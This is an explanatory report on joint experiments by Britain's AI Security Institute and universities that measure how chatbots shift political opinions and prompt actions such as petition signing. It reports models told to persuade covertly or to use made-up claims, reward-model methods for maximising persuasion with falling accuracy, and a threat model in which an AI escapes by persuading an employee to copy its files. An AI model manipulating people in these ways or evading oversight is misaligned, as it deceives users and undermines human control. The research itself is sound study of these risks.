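# Joint government and university authorship of large experiments on how AI influences people

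## What the institute and the universities each bring

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government research organisation that tests advanced AI systems and studies their possible dangers. Since 2024 it has also paid for very large experiments in which members of the public talk to AI systems. Its staff design and publish these experiments with researchers at Oxford, the London School of Economics (LSE), Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere. The best known, published in *Science* in December 2025, measured how far a conversation with a chatbot can shift a person's political opinions.

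Governments have long funded social science, usually through grants to university researchers who work and publish under their own names. In these experiments, the government body funds the research, helps design it and co-authors the papers. Officials and AI companies use the results, so it matters how the partners divide the work and what each needs from the other.

### The institute and its interest in persuasion

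The British government launched the institute in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The AI Security Institute's recruitment page, *Apply to join AISI*, says the reason was that responsible action on AI requires technical expertise in the heart of government. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that ministers had announced in April 2023 and backed with an initial £100 million. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it three jobs: to test AI systems, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between companies, governments, universities and the public. It also said the institute would not be a regulator and would take no responsibility for any company's decision to release a model.

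The institute began as part of that department, usually shortened to DSIT. In July 2026 the government announced that it would divide DSIT's functions among other departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) listed the institute among the bodies that "will move to the Cabinet Office", the department that supports the Prime Minister. The move may not be complete, because on 30 November 2026 the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT. The description was on the page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell.

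The AI Security Institute is well funded for a research group. In mid-2026 it reported funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million, without stating over how many years.

The institute's remit included persuasion from the beginning. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed "human persuasion" among the abilities that could help someone do deliberate harm, alongside cybercrime and the acquisition of weapons. It also listed "manipulation and persuasion" among the effects of AI on society, alongside biased outputs and damage to trust in institutions. The institute therefore had grounds to study both the deliberate use of AI persuasion to cause harm and persuasion as a side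 effect of ordinary use.

In February 2025, the technology secretary renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and tied its work to national security and crime in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). The institute's later *Our Research Agenda* still lists "Human Influence" as one of six areas of risk. The institute worries that people will hand more and more decisions to AI systems, which may then be able to manipulate them openly or steer them without their noticing. It argues that this could cause social instability if it happened across a whole population.

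A second argument is that influence bears on the technical dangers that most of the institute's staff work on. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the work of the institute's influence team, described humans as a weak link in many other scenarios that could end badly. For example, an AI system that a company has cut off from the internet could still get out by persuading an employee to copy its files. On this view, a measurement of persuasiveness also measures how far one can rely on human oversight.

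Most tests of AI systems don't involve members of the public. Researchers can check automatically whether a model refuses a request to manipulate someone, or have it talk to a second model that plays a user. Gausen ranked the methods roughly by cost and complexity, from lowest to highest: automated tests, attacks by expert testers, studies of real chat logs, and randomised trials with real people. Automated tests can show that a model produces persuasive-looking arguments, but whether those arguments persuade anyone depends on the reader, their existing views, and the length of the exchange. The team therefore regards randomised trials as the best available standard, and by late 2025 had run them with close to 100,000 people.

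### How a survey experiment works

The trials on political opinion are survey experiments. Researchers randomly assign people taking an online survey to different experiences, which lets them attribute differences in participants' later answers to those experiences.

Researchers usually recruit participants through an online panel company, which keeps a list of people who have agreed to take surveys for payment and invites as many as the researchers order. Because panel members are volunteers, they may differ from the wider public in age, politics or familiarity with computers, even when the company sets quotas to limit these differences.

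In an invented example, each participant reads the statement "Councils should charge drivers to enter city centres" and marks their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns each participant to one of two groups. Participants in the first group have a typed conversation with a language model instructed to argue for the charge. In the control group, nobody tries to persuade participants of anything. At the end, everyone marks the same scale again.

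The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions at the end. The AI Security Institute defines persuasion this way in *How do AI models persuade?*, its account of the 2025 study in *Science*. If the control group ends at 50 and the conversation group at 58, the effect is 8 percentage points. A few people may have moved a long way, or most people a little, so this does not mean that 8% of people changed sides.

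Experiments need a control group even when each person has already given a "before" answer, because opinions also drift for other reasons. People reconsider when they see a question twice, and some read the news between the two answers if the gap is long. This drift affects both groups alike, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. The "before" answer is still useful because it lets analysts allow for some people having started out much keener than others.

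Random assignment makes the comparison fair only if the people who drop out of each group are similar. If the conversation annoys opponents of the charge so much that they close the browser, while opponents in the control group stay, the conversation group will look more persuaded than it was. Careful researchers therefore report how many people dropped out of each group. Random assignment also can't show what happens outside the survey. Participants are paid to hold the conversation, and the AI Security Institute itself says it is unclear to what extent people would have such conversations voluntarily.

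Researchers may also be tempted to go looking for results, since a large experiment allows hundreds of possible comparisons by age, party, model or issue. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a comparison with no real effect will still give a "significant" result one time in twenty. Across twenty independent comparisons like this, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The standard remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data, normally in a public registry that records the date. Anybody can later compare the plan with the paper, and the researchers can still report unplanned findings if they label them. But the plan does not show which member of the team wanted to ask each question, which matters when one member is a government.

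### Why the samples are so large

Persuasion effects are usually small, so experiments need many participants to detect them. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from any of the institute's studies.

Opinions on a 0–100 scale vary a great deal between people, and the standard deviation (SD) measures that spread. Suppose it is 20 points. With *n* people in each group, the difference between two group averages has a typical random error of SD × √(2/*n*). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (statisticians call this 80% power) at the usual 5% significance threshold, the effect has to be about 2.8 times as large as that error. Rearranging gives:

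*n* per group ≈ 15.7 × SD² / effect²

Detecting an effect of 5 points requires 15.7 × 400 / 25, or about 250 people per group. Detecting an effect of half a point requires 15.7 × 400 / 0.25, or about 25,000 people per group, which is a hundred times as many for an effect one-tenth the size.

The interesting questions often concern differences of about half a point. Suppose one chatbot shifts opinion by 8 points and another by 8.5. Around 100 people per group would be enough to show that either of them persuades, but showing that the second persuades *more* would take about 25,000 people for each chatbot. Telling AI systems apart takes far larger samples than experiments normally use. *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, a Falling Walls interview with Kobi Hackenburg, who leads the institute's research on AI persuasion, gives this as one of the practical reasons the field had gone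 so long without good measurements. When the institute and its partners tested whether tailoring arguments to the individual helps, they found effects of less than one point. In the example above, detecting even a one-point difference would take some 6,300 people per group.

Researchers can reduce these numbers by adjusting for each person's "before" answer. If the "before" and "after" answers have a correlation of 0.8, the experiment needs only 36% as many people, or about 9,000 instead of 25,000. That is still a big experiment, and its cost grows with every extra model, issue or style of argument the team wants to compare.

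Popular accounts of these experiments tend not to distinguish participants from responses. A participant is one person, who may give several responses, each a completed session or conversation. Two responses from the same person resemble each other more than two from strangers, so 10,000 responses from 5,000 people carry less information about the public than 10,000 responses from 10,000 people, unless the design uses the repetition to show the same person different conditions. The AI Security Institute wrote of "over 76,000 participants" in the 2025 study, and Gausen spoke of 77,000 people. Whether that many different people took part depends on how often the researchers let the same person come back.

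### What each side lacks

Money is the most obvious thing universities lack. If a completed session costs £3 in payments and fees, again only for illustration, an experiment with two groups of 250 people costs £1,500, which a doctoral student might find in a departmental fund. Two groups of 25,000 cost £150,000, excluding the models and staff.

The institute also brings computing power and engineers, which matter more for some questions than others. A university team can pay to connect a survey to a commercial chatbot and learn a good deal that way, but it will learn less about why one model persuades better than another. To find that out, as Hackenburg told Falling Walls, researchers may have to build, modify and train models themselves, which takes machine-learning skill as much as social science. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged in 2023 that the development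 of advanced AI was "too often kept out of reach of academia and civil society", and promised that the institute would help to bring them in. The institute has priority access to public supercomputers, but these are also meant for the wider research community.

The institute's access to unreleased models is harder for a university to match, but it depends on the companies' consent. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) recount in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the White House asked the leading American companies in September 2026 to hold new models back from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and that the institute regained access only after 17 days. Experiments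 on models that are already public do not need this access.

A new government body has different gaps, in research skills and in reputation. Ministers had assembled the institute's first team to evaluate AI systems, while social scientists had decades of practice in designing fair opinion questions, keeping participants from dropping out and choosing sensible control groups. The institute has since hired people with these skills, so this gap was probably widest at the start. A reputation with journals takes longer to build. Editors and reviewers judge the manuscript, but they also know who has done sound work before, and in 2023 the institute had published nothing.

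Independence is the most delicate of these contributions. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". It could hardly promise independence from government, since ministers set the AI Security Institute's budget and have already changed its name. Independence from companies is also complicated, because the institute needs the goodwill of those whose products it examines. The institute also says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives because its work is sensitive. That restriction is reasonable for research on chemical weapons, but when the research is about how to change voters' minds, it gives outsiders a reason to want someone involved whose career does not depend on a ministry.

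University co-authors can provide some outside scrutiny of the institute's work, but the two sides overlap, sometimes in one person. According to Falling Walls, Hackenburg leads the institute's persuasion research while completing a doctorate at Oxford and holding a visiting fellowship at the LSE. This overlap brings experimental skill into government efficiently, but it also makes it harder to treat a university's name on a paper as an independent check.

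Each partner has something the other wants, and their partnership could make the results more or less reliable, depending on three things. The first is whether the body that pays for the experiments also chooses what they study and what they leave out. The second is who holds the data, including the full text of tens of thousands of political conversations, and whether anyone outside the team can check the results against them. The third is whether the institute, the universities, the journal or the individual researchers named on the paper risk their credibility when a published finding turns out to be wrong.

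## The 2025 study in Science

### The forerunner: single messages from 24 models

The partnership's best-known study grew out of an experiment that a mostly academic team ran in spring 2024. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* whether larger language models write more persuasive political messages. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. If persuasiveness rose steadily with size, the companies with the most computing power would soon have an unusually strong political tool.

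The team compared 24 models. Of these, 22 were publicly downloadable and ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The other two were leading commercial models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Companies refine their chatbots in different ways after general training, and those differences could look like an effect of size. The researchers therefore trained the raw version of each downloadable model on the same 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. Each of the 24 models then wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy questions, such as whether to abolish the electoral college, for a total of 720 messages.

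In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults took part through Prolific, an online panel company. Three-quarters saw an AI message, 5% saw a message by a human writer, and the remaining fifth saw no message. All of them then rated their agreement with the policy on a 0–100 scale.

A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 4.07 to 7.48. Larger models were more persuasive, but with diminishing returns. Persuasiveness rose by 1.26 points (0.65 to 1.87) for each unit of the natural logarithm of model size, or about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase, whether from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters or from 10 billion to 100 billion. When the researchers tried other curves, the best-fitting one flattened sooner, and under it a model 100 times the assumed size of the commercial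 models would gain only 1.25 points. Another curve, which fitted less well, put the possible gain at around 5 points.

The team also looked for the reason. After they adjusted for whether a message was legible, on topic and on the correct side of the argument, model size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The commercial models already scored perfectly on all three, so they had no room to improve. The team treats this explanation as tentative because they had not designed the experiment to test it.

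The six authors listed affiliations at the Oxford Internet Institute, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI), the LSE, Bocconi University in Milan and the non-profit organisation Meedan. None listed the AI Security Institute, but the June 2024 preprint, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, acknowledges partial funding from it, alongside the Turing and a grant from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder of university research. The preprint also acknowledges support from Prolific.

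The preprint ends with four next steps: conversations instead of single messages, personalisation within conversations, training models specifically to persuade, and better instructions. All four became part of the study in *Science*. The academics had published much of that study's agenda before the institute appeared as a co-author, although the institute was already one of their funders.

### Three experiments on conversation

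In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues replaced the single message with a typed conversation. *Science* published the study on the same day that *Nature* published a related one. The *Science* paper's ten authors came from the AI Security Institute, Oxford, the LSE, Stanford, MIT and Cornell, and the paper lists what each of them did.

The study consists of three survey experiments with UK adults, again recruited through Prolific. Together they produced 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, since people could take part in more than one experiment. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues.

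| Experiment | Dates | Responses | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2024 to January 2025 | 29,560 | Compare 13 models of different sizes; collect conversations for training |
| 2 | March to April 2025 | 27,605 | Test models that the team had trained to persuade |
| 3 | April to May 2025 | 19,812 | Compare four recent commercial models, with and without the team's additions |

All three followed the same routine. After a short writing test, each person received an issue at random, rated three statements about it from 0 to 100, and explained their view in their own words. They then talked to a model instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversation could last two to ten turns. People earned a fixed fee after two, but stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Finally, they rated the statements again. Most of the control group talked to an AI about something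 non-political.

The first ten issues came from YouGov polls. For the other 697, the researchers collected topics from YouGov's website and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write further statements on 15 areas of British politics, with equal numbers leaning left and right. They then removed unclear or unsuitable statements by hand. A wide range of issues matters because some opinions are much easier to change than others. In the 2024 experiment, for example, messages about veterans' healthcare had far more effect than messages about affirmative action.

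Software simultaneously randomised the model, any extra training, the persuasion strategy and whether the model had information about the person, so a single conversation could help answer several questions. For example, someone who talked to a personalised, storytelling version of GPT-4.5 counted towards the comparisons of models and strategies and the test of personalisation. This is much cheaper than running a separate experiment for each question.

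### Training a model to persuade

The second experiment tested post-training, which is any training developers apply after a model's general training to shape its behavior. The team tried three versions. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learned to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The second used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies by how persuasive they are likely to be. The third combined the two methods.

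To build the reward model, the researchers drew on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. For each, they had the text and the person's opinion before and after the conversation. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to a given point and predict how persuasive it would be.

In a live conversation, the system then worked as follows:

1. The participant typed a message.
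2. The persuading model wrote 12 possible replies, or 20 in the third experiment.
3. The reward model predicted how persuasive each would be.
4. The participant saw only the reply with the highest score.

The system shows the reply *y*ᵢ for which *R*(*h*, *y*ᵢ) is largest, where *h* is the conversation so far, *y*₁ to *y*ₖ are the possible replies and *R* is the reward model's score. The persuading model does not change, so the method depends on variety among its replies. Choosing the best of 12 nearly identical replies gains very little. The method also works with commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain, because it needs only their output.

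### Counting and checking the claims

The researchers also checked the accuracy of what the models told people. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable factual claims from 668,823 messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and the researchers counted anything above 50 as accurate.

Using one AI model to grade others is risky, so two professional fact-checkers assessed a sample of 198 messages. Their average ratings agreed well with the AI's, with correlations of 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy, where 1 would be perfect. But every message in the sample came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The most serious accuracy problems appeared in other models, and the study has no equivalent human check for those. Outsiders cannot easily do that check themselves because the authors withhold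 the raw conversations to protect privacy.

### Model size and training

The first question was again whether larger models persuade better. This time the researchers measured scale by the total computation used in a model's general training. Each tenfold increase in computation added 1.59 points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). At that rate, each additional point requires roughly four times as much computation.

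The effect was clear among the models that the team had trained the same way, at 1.83 points per tenfold increase in scale (1.42 to 2.25). Among models that companies had refined by their own methods, it was 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85), which is compatible with no effect. The researchers had preregistered the combined analysis but not this split. The scale of the commercial models is also uncertain, because the companies do not publish it. The main table lists GPT-4o's training at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, while a supplementary table lists about 1.5 × 10²⁶, four times as much.

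Two versions of GPT-4o provide the strongest evidence that persuasiveness depends on more than a model's size. The version from March 2025 was 3.50 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024 (2.91 to 4.09). It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, which were probably much larger. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap between the two versions to OpenAI's post-training, which is a reasonable inference, but only OpenAI knows everything it changed. They estimate that a model with 100 times the computation of the leading ones would gain 3.19 points, slightly less than the gain from this one update.

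The team's own training of two open models from Meta's Llama family had mixed results. The reward model added 2.32 points (1.89 to 2.75), while imitating successful conversations added 0.26 points (−0.17 to 0.69), which is indistinguishable from zero. With the reward model, the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama went from 5.93 to 8.97 points, the 51% increase reported in the study's abstract. A model small enough to run on a laptop thus matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But writing and scoring 12 replies at every turn takes extra computing, and the scorer was itself a version of GPT-4o.

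The reward model did much less for commercial models. Its effect was −0.08 points in the second experiment (−1.05 to 0.88) and 0.80 in the third (0.33 to 1.26). When the researchers combined the two experiments, the effect was 0.63 (0.21 to 1.05). They suggest that commercial models produce more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. The researchers also let the reward model choose only among replies that followed the same strategy, so they expect a less restricted version to do better.

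### Strategies and accuracy

Seven of the eight strategies came from research on political persuasion or combined ideas from it. The eighth, used for comparison, was just an instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

| Strategy | What the model had to do | Difference from the basic instruction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and pieces of evidence | +2.29 |
| Mixed | Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.37 |
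| Debate | Use rhetorical techniques from parliamentary debates | +1.26 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 |
| Storytelling | Share experiences and build a narrative | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the person's own moral values | −0.78 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 |

Conversations that used the information strategy had an average effect of 10.60 points, against 8.34 for the basic instruction. Each figure is uncertain by a little under half a point either way. The authors stress that this does not mean that storytelling and deep canvassing are weak in general. People may respond differently to a sympathetic listener when they know it is a machine.

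Strategies that produced more factual claims also tended to be more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). The correlation across strategies was 0.77, but its interval was wide (0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight strategies. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced the count of claims with people's own ratings of how much they had learned, so a counting error is an unlikely explanation. However, they randomised the instructions and not the number of claims. An instruction to use evidence may also have changed the tone or structure of the argument, and neither measure separates the effect of information from the effects of such changes.

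Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate by the study's measure. Accuracy fell in many of the conditions that increased persuasion. Under the information strategy, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made about 28 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. Grok-3's accuracy fell from 73% to 45% under the same strategy. The reward model lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by 2.22 percentage points (1.31 to 3.13). The newer GPT-4o, though persuasive, was about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one.

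GPT-4.5 scored 70% in the second experiment and 81% in the third, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o rose from 80% to 89%. The exact levels therefore call for some caution, and comparisons within one experiment are safer than comparisons between experiments.

Falsehoods could make these models more persuasive, or they could be a side effect of producing so many claims. To test this, the team told the larger Llama model to use made-up information. This version was no more persuasive than one given the ordinary information instruction (the difference was −0.73 points, with an interval from −1.74 to 0.28). Across the whole study, inaccurate claims also did not add to persuasion once the analysts controlled for the total number of claims. Both results suggest that the falsehoods are a side effect, but the first is a weak test because the instruction to deceive reduced accuracy by only 2.5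 percentage points.

### Personalisation

Fears about AI persuasion often concern microtargeting, in which a campaign adapts its message to each recipient. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no significant difference between tailored and generic messages from GPT-4. When two other researchers warned against treating this result as conclusive, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) and said they expected later experiments to find some advantage from tailoring.

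The study in *Science* found that personalisation increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. The team gave the model a person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age, gender and party. They also used this information in fine-tuning and in the reward model.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) introduced the small roles of personalisation and model size with the words "Contrary to popular concerns" in the abstract of their July 2025 preprint. In the accepted version, they dropped the phrase and wrote only that these factors "had smaller effects". The new wording is more careful, since even half a point could matter across millions of voters. The finding also covers only the kinds of personal data the team used. A company with years of someone's messages might be able to do more.

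### Combining everything, and what remained after a month

Hackenburg and colleagues then used their existing data to estimate how persuasive an AI would be with the best combination of model, training, strategy and personalisation. They trained a statistical model to predict the effect of each combination, used it to pick the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, and examined the actual results of those conversations. They made each prediction without using the conversation in question, which guards against selecting lucky results.

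The average effect in these 500 conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. Among people who had initially disagreed with the AI's position, it was 26.1 points. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The main text gives no margin of error for the 15.9 points, but with 500 people it would normally be between one and two points either way. The effect is therefore clearly larger than average, though its exact size is uncertain.

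All of these figures describe opinions immediately after the conversation. When the team asked participants again a month after the first experiment, the effect of talking to GPT-4o had fallen from 8.80 points to 3.17 (2.14 to 4.19) for the first set of conversations and from 8.99 to 3.75 (2.88 to 4.62) for the second. Thus 36% and 42% of the original effects remained, respectively.

The same follow-up weakens another of the study's findings. Immediately afterwards, a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model (1.45 to 4.43). In the third experiment, GPT-4.5 showed a similar advantage of 3.60 points (2.55 to 4.65). By contrast, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But according to the supplementary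 tables, the written message still had an effect of 3.00 points after a month (1.51 to 4.50), almost the same as the 3.17 points for conversation, so the advantage of conversation had more or less disappeared. The intervals are wide enough to allow for a modest lasting difference, and the team made the one-month comparison only with GPT-4o.

### Which findings needed a study of this size

A smaller team could have reached some of these results. The standard errors in the supplement imply that opinions still vary by about 15.5 points after adjusting for each person's first answer. With that spread, the sample-size formula gives these approximate group sizes, again for 80% power.

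| Finding | Effect (points) | People per group | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o conversation against no persuasion | 8.80 | 50 | Paid access to a commercial model |
| Largest against smallest open model | 7.46 | 70 | Training and running a model with 405 billion parameters |
| Newer against older GPT-4o | 3.50 | 310 | Paid access to a commercial model |
| Conversation against written message | 2.94 | 440 | Paid access to a commercial model |
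| Reward model on open models | 2.32 | 700 | 56,283 earlier conversations; running open models |
| Information strategy against basic instruction | 2.29 | 720 | Paid access to a commercial model |
| Reward model on commercial models | 0.63 | 9,500 | 56,283 earlier conversations |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 20,400 | Personal details from each participant |

A university group with a modest grant could have shown that chatbots change political opinions, that conversation is initially more persuasive than a written message, and that factual arguments work better than the basic instruction. It could also have found the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o, if it had thought to compare them. It could have detected the loss of accuracy too, since several gaps exceeded ten percentage points and automated checking is fairly cheap.

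The effect of personalisation is the clearest example of a finding that depended on the large sample. An experiment with 1,000 people per group would probably have found no effect, and readers might have taken that as proof that personalisation does not work. Such an experiment would probably also have missed the small average benefit of the reward model for commercial systems.

About 1,400 people would have been enough to detect the reward model's effect on open models, but the researchers first had to collect tens of thousands of conversations with known outcomes. They also needed engineers who could train and run the models. The researchers acknowledge the use of Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer at the University of Bristol. Measuring the relationship between model size and persuasion required similar resources, because a reliable slope requires many models trained in the same way.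 However, the 2024 experiment shows that academics could study model size with outside funding and without the institute as a co-author, at least for written messages.

Besides having many participants, the study tested hundreds of issues and many models together, so the team could check that a result did not depend on one topic or one product. Several small studies could do the same over time, but differences in their methods would make the results harder to combine.

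### Limits the authors acknowledge

The paid volunteers were not representative of the UK population. The researchers reweighted the analysis of model size to match the census by age, sex and education, and the results barely changed. They also cite earlier studies in which online volunteers and representative samples gave similar results. They are more confident about comparisons, such as between two strategies, than about the absolute size of the effects. That seems right, because weighting by age and education cannot correct for a greater willingness among volunteers to read arguments carefully or follow instructions.

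Some people also left before giving their final opinion. Overall dropout rates were low, between 1.7% and 3.5%, but they differed between conditions. In the first experiment, almost 11% of those who talked to the smallest model dropped out, compared with 3% for GPT-4o. The researchers repeated their analyses assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and the main results held.

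The authors regard attention as perhaps the most important limit. The most persuasive conversations were long and full of information, and it is unclear how many people would choose to have one outside a survey. Participants continued well beyond the two turns required for payment, which the authors take as a sign of interest, but they had already set aside time for a paid task. Someone at home can close the window, and a person with little interest in politics may never open it. A campaign using such a system would therefore have a smaller average effect on the electorate than on the people who talked to it, and the study does not estimate how much smaller. It also measured only what people said they thought, not whether they went on to sign a petition, give money or vote differently.

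## Later joint experiments on action, expert persuaders and information seeking

### Petitions and donations

The researchers behind the *Science* study began measuring action before the journal published their results on opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reported two experiments, from September 2025 and March 2026. Four of the five authors had also worked on the *Science* paper. Together, the authors listed affiliations with the AI Security Institute, Oxford, Stanford and the LSE.

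The experiments produced 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults on Prolific. Software assigned each person one of eight real petitions, run by organisations such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, the Electoral Reform Society and the Woodland Trust. The procedure then had four steps:

1. The participant rated their support for the petition and for the organisation on seven-point scales.
2. They had a conversation of two to ten turns with a leading commercial model. In the treatment groups, the model had instructions to win a signature without revealing that it was trying to persuade. In the control group, it discussed a neutral subject such as recycling or fluoride.
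3. The participant rated the petition and the organisation again.
4. They could then sign the petition by entering their name and email address, agreeing to receive updates from the organisation and clicking a button.

The researchers counted only people who completed the entire last step. Talking to the persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These are percentages of people rather than points on an opinion scale, so the AI gained about 13 and 20 extra signatures per 100 participants. The conversations averaged about seven minutes.

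The AI also affected what people did with money, though the sums were small. In the first experiment, each person received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could give any part of it to the organisation. The AI raised the average gift by 8p. When the researchers offered to send the money people had raised to another charity, the AI made people 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the original organisation. The result was weaker for a task in which people clicked a screen to earn money for the organisation. The AI added 2.3 clicks out of a possible 100, and this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded a petition on child poverty.

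A participant can easily move an opinion slider just to please the researchers. Giving a name and email address to a campaign is a slightly bigger commitment, so politeness is a less likely explanation for the effect on signatures. Signing is still easy, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that the results may not extend to more demanding decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated.

Better strategies can't fully explain the larger effect in the second experiment. One instruction, which told the model to provide facts about the issue, was the same in both experiments, yet its effect on signing rose from about 12 points to 16.2. By March 2026 the team had dropped GPT-4o, replaced the Claude and Gemini models with newer ones and changed two of the petitions. Any of these changes could have contributed to the increase.

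### Why effects on opinion did not predict action

The team then asked whether the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also gained the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment (five models, each given three kinds of instruction), the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

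These correlations compare versions of the AI, not people, so they do not mean that someone's opinion of a petition has no bearing on whether they sign it. They are also very uncertain, because they rest on only 15 and 8 data points. The approximate 95% intervals are −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79, so the second is compatible with quite a strong positive relationship. Random error in the estimate for each version also tends to pull a correlation towards zero.

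The results for factual information are more convincing. In the *Science* study, an instruction to present many facts had the largest effect on opinion. In the first petition experiment, the same kind of instruction raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but its effect on signing was no larger (12 points compared with 13).

The second experiment compared this instruction with seven strategies, most of them from research on how to get people to act. One had the model help the person plan exactly when and how they would sign. Another led them from a shared value to a stated intention and then to a promise. A combined version, which let the model choose from all the strategies, had the largest effect on signing (23.7 points), followed by planning (21.2) and stepwise commitment (20.6). Giving facts about the issue had the smallest effect (16.2),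 though it was among the most effective ways of changing opinion.

In analyses that the team had not planned in advance, the AI also seemed to change opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and to gain signatures mainly among those who did. This is plausible because strong supporters have little room to move up the opinion scale but may not have signed anything yet, while someone who moves from opposition to mild doubt still won't sign. Hackenburg and colleagues compare the pattern to political scientists' distinction between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. They also checked whether it arose only because supporters were already near the top of the scale, and concluded that it did not.

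This limits what the *Science* study, which ranked models, training methods and strategies by their effect on opinion, can show about behaviour. A campaign that used the ranking to choose a strategy for collecting signatures would have chosen the least effective of the eight, though it would still have gained many signatures. The petition experiments did not include the reward model or personalisation, so they do not show whether either makes people more likely to act. The *Science* study remains good evidence about opinions, which matter in their own right, for example when people answer a poll or decide which arguments to repeat to friends.

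### AI against expert humans

Neither study had compared AI with a skilled person attempting the same task. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, using 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. The researchers again came from the institute, Oxford, Stanford and the LSE. The first three experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions using the same 0–100 scale as before. Participants exchanged typed messages with a partner without learning whether it was a person or an AI. The AI followed the information strategy from the *Science* study.

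The team looked for strong human competitors in several places and used a representative group of 132 Prolific workers as a baseline. To find the most persuasive members of the public, it held a separate four-round knockout tournament in which 1,154 people had 9,475 conversations over three weeks. It invited about the top tenth to the main experiment, and 87 took part.

The team then recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions and 11 continental champions. The debaters chose the ten policy questions by vote, and the team paid them for about eight hours of research. The team later recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers. All these groups except the baseline competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

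| Persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | 95% interval | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 132 | 4.7 | 3.3 to 6.1 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.8 to 8.7 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.4 to 8.5 | 5.9 |
| Debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 6.8 to 9.7 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 7.7 to 11.8 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from the experiment that included them, while its other leads are based on its average result across three experiments. In the first experiment alone, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points.

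The tournament winners were clearly better persuaders than ordinary workers. The champions were only about one point better than the tournament winners, and the intervals overlap. No individual persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average. The AI led on all ten policy questions, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

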